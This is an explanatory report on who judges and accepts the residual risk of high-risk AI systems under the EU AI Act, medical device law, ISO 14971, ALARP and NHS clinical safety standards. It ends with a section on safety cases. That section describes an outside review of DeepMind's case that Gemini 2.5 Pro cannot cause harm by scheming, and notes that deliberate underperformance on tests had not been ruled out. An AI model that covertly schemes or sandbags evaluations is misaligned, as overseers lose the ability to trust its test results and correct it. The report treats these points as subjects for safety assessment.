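The Act treats two groups of AI systems as high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, scoring people's credit and deciding who gets welfare benefits. Annex I lists EU product-safety laws, and an AI system falls under it if the system is a product regulated by those laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment. The invented hospital's scan reader would almost certainly fall under Annex I as a medical device, and a system that sorts disability claims for a European welfare office would fall under Annex III.

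The duties for Annex III systems were due to start in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 as the start date for Annex I systems, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. As of December 2026, the Act therefore does not yet oblige anyone to judge the residual risk of a high-risk system acceptable. General-purpose models come under separate rules and a separate EU code.

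Some older systems may never have to comply. If a developer lawfully sells one unit of a scan reader before August 2028, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. The update that raised the share of missed cancers from 5% to 7% might end this exemption, but only if retraining the AI counts as a significant design change. Systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

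### The developer's judgement

*Article 9*, in the European Commission's online text of the Act, requires the developer to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. The developer must remove or reduce these risks through design as far as is technically feasible, add safeguards against those it cannot eliminate, and give the operator information and, where appropriate, training. It must also test the system against measures and probability thresholds it set beforehand. The residual risk of each hazard, and of the system overall, must then be such that it "is judged to be acceptable".

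That phrase does not specify who makes the judgement. The duty falls on the developer as a company, so its board, a safety committee or a product manager could decide. Somebody at the company must sign a declaration that the system conforms to the Act, but the declaration covers all the requirements at once and need not mention how many cancers the AI misses. The developer must also document its risk management, so a regulator who requests the file should find the judgement there, though not necessarily the name of the person who made it.

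Article 9 also covers only risks that the developer can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. A developer can warn a hospital that tired radiologists overlook things, so that risk probably counts. But it can do little about a national shortage of radiologists, and may leave such risks out of its calculation even if they eventually harm patients.

The Act does not define "acceptable", and lawyers disagree about how much a developer must spend on reducing risk. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026), reads Article 9(5) as a version of ALARP, under which a developer must keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefits. Others think a plain comparison of costs and benefits is enough. Suppose retraining the scan reader would cost €12 million and prevent harm worth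 €8 million. On a plain comparison, the developer can leave the AI as it is. Under ALARP it probably has to retrain it, because a cost one and a half times the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate. The same 5% could therefore be acceptable on one reading but not the other.

The calculation is even harder when the harm is to someone's rights. Teichmann points out that the Act sets no numerical threshold for acceptable bias or loss of privacy. It leaves design choices to developers, and leaves standards bodies and regulators to work out acceptable levels over time.

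Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, doubted that developers or standards bodies had the standing to decide which risks are acceptable, and argued that regulators should make these judgements or at least guide them. They were writing about drafts of the law, but most of their worries apply to the final version. Commercial developers have an interest in resolving uncertainty in the way that costs them less. Standards bodies consist mostly of people from the technology industry, who have little experience of human rights. The European Parliament had wanted developers to involve experts and outside stakeholders, where relevant, in judging what was acceptable. The final Article 9 doesn't require this, so a developer need not consult patients before judging a risk to them acceptable.

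### What a certificate attests

The Act calls an outside assessor a "notified body", an organisation that a member state has designated to check whether products meet EU requirements. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, developers of most high-risk systems in Annex III, including those for employment, education, welfare, policing and migration, assess the systems themselves without a notified body. In this procedure, which *Annex VI* calls "internal control", the developer checks its own documents and processes against the requirements. Nobody outside the developer would have to examine the welfare office's system before it went on sale, even though it could wrongly refuse thousands of people.

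Biometric systems, such as facial recognition, are the exception within Annex III. Their developers may assess their own systems only if they have fully applied the official technical standards or, where these exist, the Commission's common specifications. If neither exists, they must use a notified body.

Annex I products follow the assessment procedure in their own safety law, with the AI Act's requirements added. A notified body would normally assess the scan reader. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the outside assessment if it follows approved standards, and the 2026 amendments make clear that adding AI does not remove this option. To use it for a product with AI, the manufacturer must also follow standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for the AI.

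The European Commission's *Annex VII* describes an assessment by a notified body. The assessors examine the developer's quality management and technical documents, including the training and test data where relevant. They can demand more evidence, run their own tests and, as a last resort, inspect the trained model. If they are satisfied, they issue a certificate that identifies the system and gives their conclusions and any conditions for the certificate's validity. Medical devices get their certificates under device law instead, but the assessors have the same powers to test the AI and inspect the model.

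Assessors who issue a certificate attest that the system meets the requirements, one of which is that the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable". They therefore have to consider that risk to some extent, and they can refuse a certificate if the developer's reasoning is poor. But Annex VII doesn't require them to decide whether finding cancers faster is worth missing one in twenty, and they have no say in which hospitals use the AI. They vouch for how the developer reached its decision without accepting the risk themselves.

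A regulator that licenses a driverless taxi service in a city accepts the remaining risk because it decides whether the taxis may run, whereas a notified body decides only whether a product may carry a mark.

### The longer tradition in medical devices

Medical device manufacturers have had to make these judgements for decades. Their main guide is ISO 14971, an international risk management standard that requires a much fuller record than the text of Article 9(5) does. The standard doesn't set a level of acceptable risk, so each manufacturer writes its own criteria into a plan, which makes them harder to change after seeing the test results.

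Suppose the scan reader's developer writes that the AI may miss no more than 4% of cancers. In testing it misses 5%, and the engineers can't practicably improve it. ISO 14971 then lets the developer ask whether the medical benefits outweigh the residual risk. If a radiologist working alone misses 8%, the developer may well conclude that they do. If the benefits don't outweigh the risk, the developer has to change the AI, narrow its intended use or give up on it. The file would show that the AI failed its original criterion and why the developer went ahead anyway, which is more useful to an investigator than a file that only calls the risk "acceptable".

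The manufacturer must then judge the overall residual risk, because small risks add up. Suppose a company tolerates any single hazard that seriously harms fewer than one patient in 10,000. A device with twelve separate hazards, each seriously harming 0.8 patients in 10,000, stays under the limit for each hazard but harms nearly one patient in 1,000. Before the device goes on sale, people with suitable authority must also review whether the company has carried out its plan and whether the overall residual risk is acceptable. The plan must assign them that responsibility, so the standard comes fairly close to naming a risk acceptor.

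Fraser and Bello y Villarino recount that the European Commission objected to ISO 14971 in 2010 because the standard let manufacturers weigh costs when EU law required them to reduce risks "as far as possible". EU device law now defines that phrase as reducing risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. Under this definition, a manufacturer does not have to prevent every missed cancer by building an AI that flags every scan as suspicious, because such an AI would be useless.

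ISO 14971 also requires manufacturers to disclose significant residual risks to users, and EU device law requires them to inform users of any residual risks. The Commission's 2021 draft of Article 9 of the AI Act, which Fraser and Bello y Villarino reprint, included a similar rule that residual risks "shall be communicated to the user", but the final article does not. Patients wouldn't have gained much from this rule, because the draft used "user" for the organisation operating the system. The user of a scan reader is likewise the hospital or its radiologists, not the patient.

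### What the operator learns

The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the developer of a high-risk system to provide instructions that include its intended purpose, how accurate it is and by what measure, and what might reduce that accuracy. The instructions must also describe the known or foreseeable circumstances in which the system could endanger people's health, safety or rights, and the human oversight it needs. The hospital would therefore learn that the AI misses 5% of cancers and that a radiologist should read every scan, but not necessarily that the developer had aimed for 4% or why it settled for 5%.

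The hospital's officer was also waiting to hear about the update that misses 7%. The instructions must be correct and accompany the system, so those for the new version would have to give the new figure. Article 13 doesn't require the developer to draw attention to the change, so she might have to find it herself in a revised manual. If the update amounts to a "substantial modification", the system must go through a new conformity assessment, but the developer is responsible for that assessment and the hospital has no part in it.

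In the United States, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is closer to the sentence that the EU dropped. It recommends that the developer document the negative residual risks, defined as the sum of all unmitigated risks, to both the organisations that buy the system and its end users. NIST expects this to make the developer think harder about releasing the product and to inform its users. The framework also recommends that someone determine whether development or deployment should go ahead, and that senior executives take responsibility for decisions about risk.

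A developer that did all of this would leave an excellent record. But the framework is voluntary, and its wording is so broad that a developer could write "the system may produce inaccurate results" and say that it had documented the risk. A buyer who wants to know how many cancers the system misses should ask for the contract to state the figure.

### What the operator must do

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the operator must follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and monitor how the system performs. If the operator has reason to think the system endangers people even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the developer and the authorities and stop using the system. *Operation and Monitoring of an AI System*, a training text on EU data protection, states that operators need not adopt any measures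 themselves under the AI Act, which is hard to reconcile with the duty to stop using a dangerous system.

The manager who ended the second reading would have broken these rules, because the instructions required that reading. The rules would do less about the radiologists who hurried. Article 26 leaves an operator free to organise its own staff for oversight, and it ties monitoring to the instructions. If the instructions don't require the hospital to count what the second reading catches, the hospital could follow them all and never discover that missed cancers had risen from 40 to 80.

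Some operators must also assess how a system could affect people's rights before they first use it. This duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and banks and insurers that use AI for certain decisions about customers. The European Commission's *Recital 96* includes education, healthcare and housing among these public services. *Article 27* requires these operators to describe who is likely to be affected, what specific harms those people could suffer, how staff will oversee the system, and what will happen if the harms occur, including how people can complain. The operators send the results to the national authority.

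Article 27 comes closer than any other part of the Act to making an operator examine a risk from the point of view of the people who bear it. Under the article, the welfare office must describe the risk of wrongly refusing disabled claimants, but no one there has to decide whether that risk is worth running. The article applies only to Annex III systems, so it does not cover the scan reader, even in a public hospital.

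The people affected learn little about the risks. Operators of Annex III systems must tell people when AI makes or helps to make decisions about them, but don't have to say how often the AI is wrong. Public bodies must also register their use of such systems in an EU database, with a summary of their assessment, and a claimant may find useful information there. Article 26 gives the hospital's patients no similar right, because the scan reader is an Annex I product.

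It is too early to say how well operators will do any of this, but the first signs aren't encouraging. In IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a practitioner who helps organisations prepare for the Act reports repeatedly seeing the same gaps in their evidence. A common misconception among these organisations is that compliance is "the vendor's job". An operator that believes this will probably not record a decision it thinks the developer has already made. The practitioner's account is based on clients rather than a survey.

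### One missed cancer in twenty

The scan reader's 5% shows where the record ends. The table assumes that everyone does exactly what the AI Act, device law and ISO 14971 require.

| Stage | What the record contains | Who normally sees it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's risk file | The 5%, the original 4% criterion and the reasons for going ahead | The developer, the notified body, regulators who ask | How many patients each hospital will scan |
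| Certificate | That the AI meets the requirements, with any conditions | The developer, and buyers who ask | Any decision that the missed cancers are acceptable |
| Instructions for use | The 5% and the need for a second reading | The hospital | Why the developer thought 5% acceptable |
| Hospital's records | Who oversees the AI, and its logs | The hospital, regulators who ask | The 40 cancers that both readings miss, and anyone's decision to accept them |
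| Patient's letter | The result of the scan | The patient | All of the above |

The developer keeps its reasons for accepting the risk in its own file, and nobody beyond the hospital is told the 5% figure. The figure of 40 missed cancers does not have to be recorded anywhere. In the original example, the medical board calculated it and signed beneath it, which was good practice, but Article 26 would not have required the board to do so.

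### Who pays

Contracts add many pages to this chain but little information about risk acceptance. In 2025, OpenAI's terms of use for consumers outside Europe limited its liability to the greater of 100 dollars or what the user had paid for the service in the previous twelve months. Someone who paid 20 dollars a month could therefore claim at most 240 dollars under the terms, however much harm a bad answer had done. The terms also instructed users to check the output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate, but gave no estimate of how often those checks would find errors.

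Courts don't always enforce such limits. In the EU, a new directive on defective products covers software sold from 9 December 2026 and prevents developers from using a contract to escape liability to people their products injure. Even where a limit holds, it only changes who pays. No such clause records that anyone at OpenAI, or any user, considered the chance of a dangerous answer and decided it was low enough.

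An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's legal costs and damages. In their 2025 business terms, OpenAI and Anthropic both promised to defend paying customers against claims that their services infringed intellectual property. That could help a customer sued by a novelist, but it would not help if the customer's chatbot gave advice that put someone in hospital.

Insurers have been withdrawing cover for some of these risks. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm arising from generative AI from general liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted a broader exclusion, for other kinds of policy, that applies to almost any use of AI. Suppose a hardware shop's chatbot tells a customer to mix bleach with ammonia. If the shop's insurer added one of Verisk's clauses at the last renewal,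 the shop may have to pay for the customer's injuries itself. The chatbot is no more dangerous than before, but more of the risk now falls on the shop, whose owner may not have noticed the new clause or accepted that risk.

The AI Act requires a developer that builds a high-risk system on another company's model to have a written agreement with that company, setting out the information, technical access and help the developer will get. The 2026 amendments allow fines for companies that ignore this requirement. The agreement must cover what the developer needs to comply with the Act, but it doesn't have to state which company accepts which risk.

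A different rule lets a supplier avoid disclosure altogether. If a software firm turns a general-purpose chatbot into a tool for sorting disability claims, the firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system and has to judge that system's residual risk. The chatbot's original developer must normally help, and under the amended Act, this includes telling the firm about "known limitations and failure modes". But the developer owes no such help if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. That statement may be a sincere refusal to accept the risk, but it is easy to write, and the developer can keep charging customers who ignore it. The firm then has to judge the risk knowing less about the model.

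The hospital's contract could give its officer the notice that Article 13 doesn't guarantee her. It could state the 5%, require the developer to give a month's warning of any update that changes that figure, and name the people on each side who have approved it. Whoever signs for the hospital would still need authority over patients' safety, which a purchasing manager usually lacks, and the patients would not be parties to the contract.

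### Developer or operator

The developer has a good claim to make the decision. It knows how the AI was trained and where it fails, and it is usually the only party that can fix the problems. It can also test the AI once on thousands of known cancers, and it would be wasteful for fifty hospitals to repeat that test. Many operators couldn't run it, and the IAPP practitioner's clients seem to have trouble even documenting how they use the systems they buy.

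But the developer doesn't know how many people its AI's 5% miss rate will harm. The AI misses 100 cancers a year at the invented hospital, but in a specialist clinic where 10% of scans show cancer, it would miss 500 in the same number of scans. The training text on data protection makes a similar point about volume: an error rate that seems tolerable at a thousand outputs a day may be unacceptable at a million. The harm also depends on what the AI is compared with, and only the operator can make that comparison. In a region with no radiologists, an AI that finds 95% of cancers could save many lives, but in a hospital that already double-reads every scan, it might make things worse.

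The developer wants to sell the system and the hospital's manager wanted to save on radiologists, which is a reason to make each party write down its decision where the other can read it. The developer should decide whether the AI is good enough to sell for a stated use under stated conditions. The operator should decide, knowing the expected number of missed cancers, whether to expose its own patients to the AI. England's NHS already divides the work roughly this way, with one clinical safety standard for manufacturers and another for the organisations that use their products.

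This arrangement fails when the operator can't realistically judge the risks. The owner of the hardware shop can't estimate how often a chatbot will recommend a poisonous mixture, and neither can someone asking it about a stain at home. The developer may be the only party able to make an informed decision for them, and telling them in its terms to check the answers doesn't transfer that decision to them.

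EU law may make it easier for national governments to demand more of operators than of developers. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum, so national authorities may examine the effects on rights more rigorously before a system goes into use. Developers' duties, however, are the same across the EU, largely so that AI products can circulate freely. If that is right, a government could probably require its own welfare office to have a named official sign for the risk of wrongly refusing disabled claimants, but could not require this of the company that built the system.

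## Safety cases: what is accepted and who understands it

The invented hospital's medical board signed off on a figure of 40 missed cancers a year, but its minutes might not record why anyone believed that figure. A safety case would supply the reasoning. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the British nuclear industry's first formal use of safety cases to 1965. Carmakers and health services have since adopted them, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety policies.

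### Claims, arguments, evidence and objections

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "the scan reader, checked by a radiologist, leaves no more than 40 cancers a year undetected at this hospital". It then divides this into smaller claims, here that the AI misses no more than 100 of the year's 2,000 cancers and that the radiologists catch at least 60 of those. Each smaller claim needs evidence. The developer's test results might support the first, and a trial in which radiologists read scans with known cancers might support the second.

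The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. If the developer tested the AI on scans from another country, the 5% miss rate from those tests applies to this hospital only if the patients and scanners are similar enough, and whoever writes the safety case has to explain why they think so. Feakins and colleagues criticise one safety case for an AI system because it attaches evidence directly to a claim without an argument connecting them.

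Safety engineers call a known objection a "defeater". For example, the radiologists in the trial knew that someone was watching them, so they may have read more carefully than usual. The people writing the safety case can answer this objection by counting what the second reading catches in an ordinary week, or they can weaken the claim. If doubt remains, someone has to decide whether to accept it. At the invented hospital, the objection turned out to be correct, as hurried radiologists caught 20 cancers instead of 60.

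Work on a safety case should start when development begins, and revising it should continue until the system goes out of use. When the manager moved the radiologists to other work, the argument for 40 no longer held, and anyone maintaining the case would have had to rewrite it or withdraw the claim.

### As low as reasonably practicable

British law usually judges whether something is safe enough by asking whether its risks are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a test that Teichmann also reads into the EU AI Act. The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner who died when the side of an unsupported roadway collapsed. The Court of Appeal weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and required the employer to prove that these were grossly disproportionate to the risk.

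Suppose the hospital values finding a cancer in time at £60,000. Another part-time radiologist would cost £100,000 a year and find 10 of the 40 missed cancers, a benefit of £600,000, so the hospital has to hire her. A third reading of every scan would cost £900,000 and find two more, a benefit of £120,000. The cost is seven and a half times the benefit, so the hospital can probably reject the third reading and accept the remaining 30 missed cancers.

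The board that accepted 40 would therefore have failed the test, although it had the authority and the right number. Under ALARP, a good record of acceptance also lists the safeguards the organisation rejected and why. Some risks are too high to accept, whatever it would cost to reduce them. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, uses a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year as its guideline limit for workers.

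The duty holder is whoever the law makes responsible for controlling the risk, usually an employer. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, British employers owe this duty to the public as well as to their staff. An employer can pay consultants to write its safety case, but it keeps the duty. While it runs the system, it must either reduce each risk further or accept it and be ready to show why it could not reasonably do more.

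This makes it hard for a duty holder to tolerate a known risk without deciding to. But the duty usually falls on an organisation, as it does under the EU AI Act, so the record may not name the person who accepted the 30 missed cancers.

### Two safety cases for one product

England's health service asks both the manufacturer of a health IT system and the organisation that deploys it to write their own safety cases. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the deploying organisation. Each also appoints its own clinical safety officer and keeps its own hazard log.

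NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* explains that a hazard log lists every hazard the organisation has considered and records, for each, the possible harm to patients, the safeguards and a final risk assessment. The safety case then presents that analysis as an argument.

The clinical safety officer must be a registered health or care professional, such as a doctor or nurse. She reviews the risks, makes sure her organisation manages them before the system goes into use, and gives "clinical sign-off". The invented hospital lacked a named officer much like this one. However, members of NHS England's focus groups worried that officers' skills and support vary between organisations. An officer with no protected time and little backing from senior managers may find it hard to refuse sign-off.

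The two logs are linked when the manufacturer relies on a safeguard that only the buyer can provide. Under DCB0129, the manufacturer must tell the buyer about any such safeguard, and under DCB0160, the buyer must assess it and put it in place (NHS, *DCB standards vs ISO 14971*). The standards therefore require the manufacturer to give the buyer some of the information that the EU AI Act does not guarantee.

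The wording of these documents can obscure who has accepted which risks. PRSB's *Clinical Referral clinical safety case report*, written for a standard on referral letters, not an AI system, describes some residual risk as "transferred (with guidance) to the implementers". A manufacturer can hand over the job of controlling a risk in this way, but nobody at the hospital has accepted the risk until someone there reads the guidance and decides to go ahead.

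### One hazard in two logs

Ambient scribes are AI tools that listen to a consultation and draft the clinical notes. In July 2026 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in Britain, confirmed that a scribe is not a medical device if it only transcribes, summarises, drafts letters or suggests clinical codes for a clinician to review. Such tools therefore need no certificate under device law. NHS England keeps a registry of suppliers, but the suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England checks only whether their submissions are complete, according to its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*. Much of the work of judging the risk falls to the two safety officers.

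These tools make errors. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, clinicians checked 12,999 sentences from 18 experimental set-ups and found a 1.47% rate of invented or false content and a 3.45% rate of omissions. Refining the instructions and workflow reduced major errors considerably, so a current product may do better. TORTUS, which makes an ambient scribe, classed 30% of the false content in its own experiment as "negation", meaning the draft contradicted a clinical fact.

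An invented example shows how a negation error would pass through the two logs. A patient tells her doctor that penicillin once made her throat swell, but the draft records that she has no allergies. If the doctor approves the draft, a colleague may later prescribe penicillin, which could kill her.

The supplier's safety officer enters this hazard in the DCB0129 log. In tests, the tool got an allergy wrong in 1 draft in 2,000. The supplier has already made the tool highlight every statement about allergies, and relies on clinicians to check each draft. It assumes they will catch 90% of these errors, which leaves 1 wrong note in 20,000.

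An NHS trust, which runs hospitals, buys the tool and expects to produce 300,000 notes a year. Its own officer calculates that 150 of the drafts will be wrong and that, if clinicians correct 90% of these as the supplier claims, 15 wrong notes will remain. She doubts the 90%, so she runs a simulated clinic with 100 deliberately faulty drafts. The clinicians correct only 70, which suggests that 45 wrong notes a year would get through. The trust then adds software that compares each note with the allergies already in the patient's record. This should catch 27 of the 45, leaving 18.

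| | Supplier's log (DCB0129) | Trust's log (DCB0160) |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with a wrong allergy | 1 in 2,000 | 150 a year |
| Clinicians' review | Supplier assumes they catch 90% | They caught 70% in the trust's test |
| Other safeguards | The tool highlights allergies | Comparison with the record catches 27 a year |
| Wrong notes that remain | 1 in 20,000 | 18 a year |

Most of the 18 would do no harm, because few of those patients would be given the wrong drug before someone noticed. But if the officer had copied the supplier's figure into her log, the trust would have accepted 15 wrong notes a year while producing 45.

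TORTUS deals with this problem by rating the harm from each error as if no clinician reviewed the note. A buyer with this rating can see how much depends on the review, and can then measure for herself how well the review works.

NHS England recommends ongoing audits of clinical notes, using data that the trust collects and analyses independently of the manufacturer. Auditing random notes would be a poor way to check this hazard, because if the trust checked 200 a month, it would find one of these wrong notes about every seven years. The officer would learn much more by repeating the test with faulty drafts.

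NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter to trusts signed jointly with the MHRA, makes users responsible for reviewing and approving the tool's output. Someone has to check the notes, and the clinician is well placed to do it because she was in the room. She is also the obvious candidate for what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, the person blamed for a system's failures despite having limited control over it, since her name is on the note and the trust knew that clinicians would miss about three errors in ten. The letter also tells boards to ensure clear lines of accountability and to secure contractual rights to manage changes, including updates to the AI model.

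The Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which investigates risks to patients in England, is looking into AI scribes. It will examine how people understand accountability for the tools' safety, both locally and nationally, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *AI scribes in the NHS*.

Patients hear more about their data than about the tool's errors. Under NHS England's guidance, a trust should explain what it records, what the tool will produce and who will use it, and give patients a chance to object. The guidance does not include telling them about the 18 wrong notes. A hospital that buys a scribe can often get the supplier's safety reasoning. Accurx, for example, provides its DCB0129 documents on request.

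### The standards under review

The current versions of both standards date from 2018, before tools like these were in use. NHS England held 11 focus groups in 2025, and all of them identified gaps, including in the governance of AI. It then ran a public consultation from 29 June to 11 September 2026 (NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*). One question was whether the standards should cover organisations' accountability for risks that pass from one system to another, which is the weak point in the handover between the two logs. Another was how far patients and the public should be informed or involved. NHS England plans to publish a report on the responses and how it proposes to revise the standards.

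NHS England calls the standards mandatory, but for now health and care bodies only have to "have regard to" them, which means they must consider the standards but may depart from them for a good reason. Changes to the law that took effect in July 2025 and February 2026 allow future versions to bind both these bodies and IT suppliers. Until a binding version is in force, a trust that runs an ambient scribe without a safety case may have ignored good practice without clearly breaking the law.

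### An outside review of DeepMind's case

Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro concerned scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. DeepMind claimed that the model, when used inside the company, lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming. It argued that an AI would need both situational awareness, meaning an understanding of its own circumstances, and stealth at the level of the most skilled humans. DeepMind used tests to argue that the model lacked at least one of these abilities.

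Six outsiders reviewed this case for about a day a week over three months. They came from the non-profit SaferAI, the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, and City St George's, University of London. They report the results in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). DeepMind clarified its main claim for them before they began and had a chance to comment on a draft, but otherwise had little contact with them.

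The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method that requires them to look for objections as well as check the logic. Each reviewer read the case alone before the group discussed it, so that they would not all settle on the same worries. They then worked out for themselves how the model might cause harm, searched for counterexamples, judged how strongly the tests supported the claims, and wrote three "counter-cases" against the parts the argument depended on most.

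DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", and had written elsewhere that society should decide what counts, so the reviewers had to supply their own definition. They used a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

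The reviewers also disputed the premise that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more, without anyone needing to be stealthy. Their other main example, a software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012, is weaker evidence because it falls below their own threshold. DeepMind could reply that its premise concerns sabotage, not accidents, but it would then need evidence about sabotage. The reviewers found only a short paragraph asserting that oversight of employees had generally worked.

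The tests moderately supported the claim that the model did poorly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the dangerous abilities in real use. DeepMind had also not ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming. Some of the dangerous abilities also make an AI more useful, so DeepMind has commercial reasons to keep improving them. The reviewers wanted the safety case to specify what behaviour would invalidate it, which would amount to a condition of acceptance.

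The reviewers hold that a safety case must be complete before anyone accepts the residual risk of a safety-critical system. Any remaining objection must be no more than a residual doubt, and someone must have assessed, communicated and accepted the risk it poses. DeepMind listed some objections to its own safety case but stated that the case would still hold in the near future. The reviewers took this to mean that DeepMind considered the remaining risks acceptable. But DeepMind had neither estimated those risks nor explained why they were acceptable, so by the reviewers' standard nobody could accept them yet.

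This verdict is severe, because the reviewers judged the case by the standard for deployment although they could not tell whether DeepMind used it when deploying the model or wrote it as exploratory research. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, and some of the missing analysis may exist inside DeepMind. They also praised the case as unusually explicit and attributed its gaps to the state of the field. It is fair to conclude that the published case doesn't justify accepting the risk, but not that DeepMind accepted it carelessly.

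### Whether the person deciding understands

Even a complete safety case is of little use if the person who signs it doesn't understand it. Two of the reviewers and four new co-authors address this problem in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026). They point out that writing a good safety case used to be evidence that its authors understood the system. Developers now work under more time pressure, and an AI can write a case that looks coherent although no human understands it.

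They propose that the decision-maker write a "personal understanding statement", whose main claim is that she understands enough to make this decision. She has to understand the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision and the consequences of getting it wrong, and why she faces this decision rather than another. A trust's officer who lacked the last of these could thoroughly understand two ambient scribes and choose the safer one without asking whether the trust should hire typists instead.

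For each of these subjects she should show five abilities. The questions in the last column apply them to the trust's penicillin hazard.

| Ability | What the decision-maker must do | Question for the trust's officer |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Trace how the main claims follow from the evidence | Why do you expect 18 wrong notes a year and not 150? |
| Explain | Retell the argument in her own words | How would you explain the 18 to a patient with an allergy? |
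| Predict | Say what would follow from a change | What happens to the 18 if appointments become five minutes shorter? |
| Challenge | Come up with plausible objections | Did the clinicians in your test know that some drafts were faulty? |
| Revise | Say how the case would have to change to support the decision | What else would you need to know before using the tool in the emergency department? |

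She also keeps a register of what she does not understand, and records whether her decision depends on understanding each entry. The officer may not know how the tool recognises speech, which hardly matters if its error rate is well established. But if she doesn't know how the supplier arrived at 1 in 2,000, she has to find out, justify relying on someone who does know, or decline to decide.

A register like this would help an investigator apply Thompson's test for excusable ignorance, because it would show which gaps the officer knew about and why she thought they did not matter.

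Nobody has yet tested whether the method can tell a decision-maker who understands from one who doesn't. A team of four tried it out by role-play over 12 weeks, with some playing the experts who write the safety case and others playing the person who decides. In their scenario, the chief executive of a robotics company wants to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5. The team devised tests of the decision-maker's understanding for every subject and ability, but nobody took them.

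The exercise changed the imaginary decision. The team considered reusing DeepMind's safety case, but it covered use inside Google, where DeepMind could make assumptions about oversight. The reviewers had also put severe harm at more than $1 billion, while the robotics company wanted to keep losses below $10 million. The team could not justify deployment as the chief executive had first framed it, so they changed the decision to whether to invest in more safeguards and evidence. Writing the statements also made team members admit gaps in their understanding, although they had worked on the case.

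These results are encouraging but limited, because the method's developer supported the team and no real money or deadline was at stake. Barrett and colleagues also leave open how a chief executive should justify relying on a technical director who relies on a head of research, who in turn relies on the safety engineers. This is another form of the problem of many hands, in which understanding rather than blame is spread across many people. An American official who reviews seven systems every working day could not produce a serious statement for each, so the method probably suits a few important decisions better than routine ones.

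### Confirmation bias

People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to conclude that it is. An official inquiry found this problem in the safety case for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft, after one caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006. Commercial pressure makes the problem worse when a developer writes the case for its own product. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they damage people's thinking, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead.

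Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt is describing safety cases done badly. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a decision. Feakins and colleagues think AI developers make this likely by writing the case after they have built the model, when the main argument left is that tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers also test their engines, but they call an engine safe mainly because of how they designed it. A team that records hazards from the start can still change the design when it finds a serious one.

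This answers only part of the objection, because a team can fool itself at the start of a project as well as at the end. The better reply is that a safety case exposes the assumptions behind acceptance. The reviewers could challenge the premise about human oversight because DeepMind had written it down. If DeepMind had published only test scores, the reviewers would have had to guess why it thought the scores were good enough.

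A written premise helps only if someone challenges it. DeepMind chose to publish its case, and one round of review took about four person-months of work. A developer in a hurry to release a model may not want to wait for that. There is also no sign that the review changed a decision. So far, there is better evidence that safety cases help outsiders criticise a decision to accept risk than that they help developers decide well.

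Some AI researchers would add to the safety case a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of the idea meant risk cases to replace safety cases rather than accompany them. The DeepMind reviewers' counter-cases served a similar purpose on a smaller scale. A trust could do something similar by asking a clinician from outside the project to spend a day arguing that its ambient scribe is unsafe. The supplier's assumption that clinicians catch 90% of the errors would be the obvious place to start.

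## What frontier developers publish about their release decisions

Outsiders could criticise DeepMind's safety case because DeepMind chose to publish it. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, now have less choice about whether to publish something. An EU code and a Californian law both call for them to describe how they assess catastrophic risks and decide whether to go ahead, but neither requires them to tell the public who accepted the risk of a particular model.

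### The EU Code of Practice

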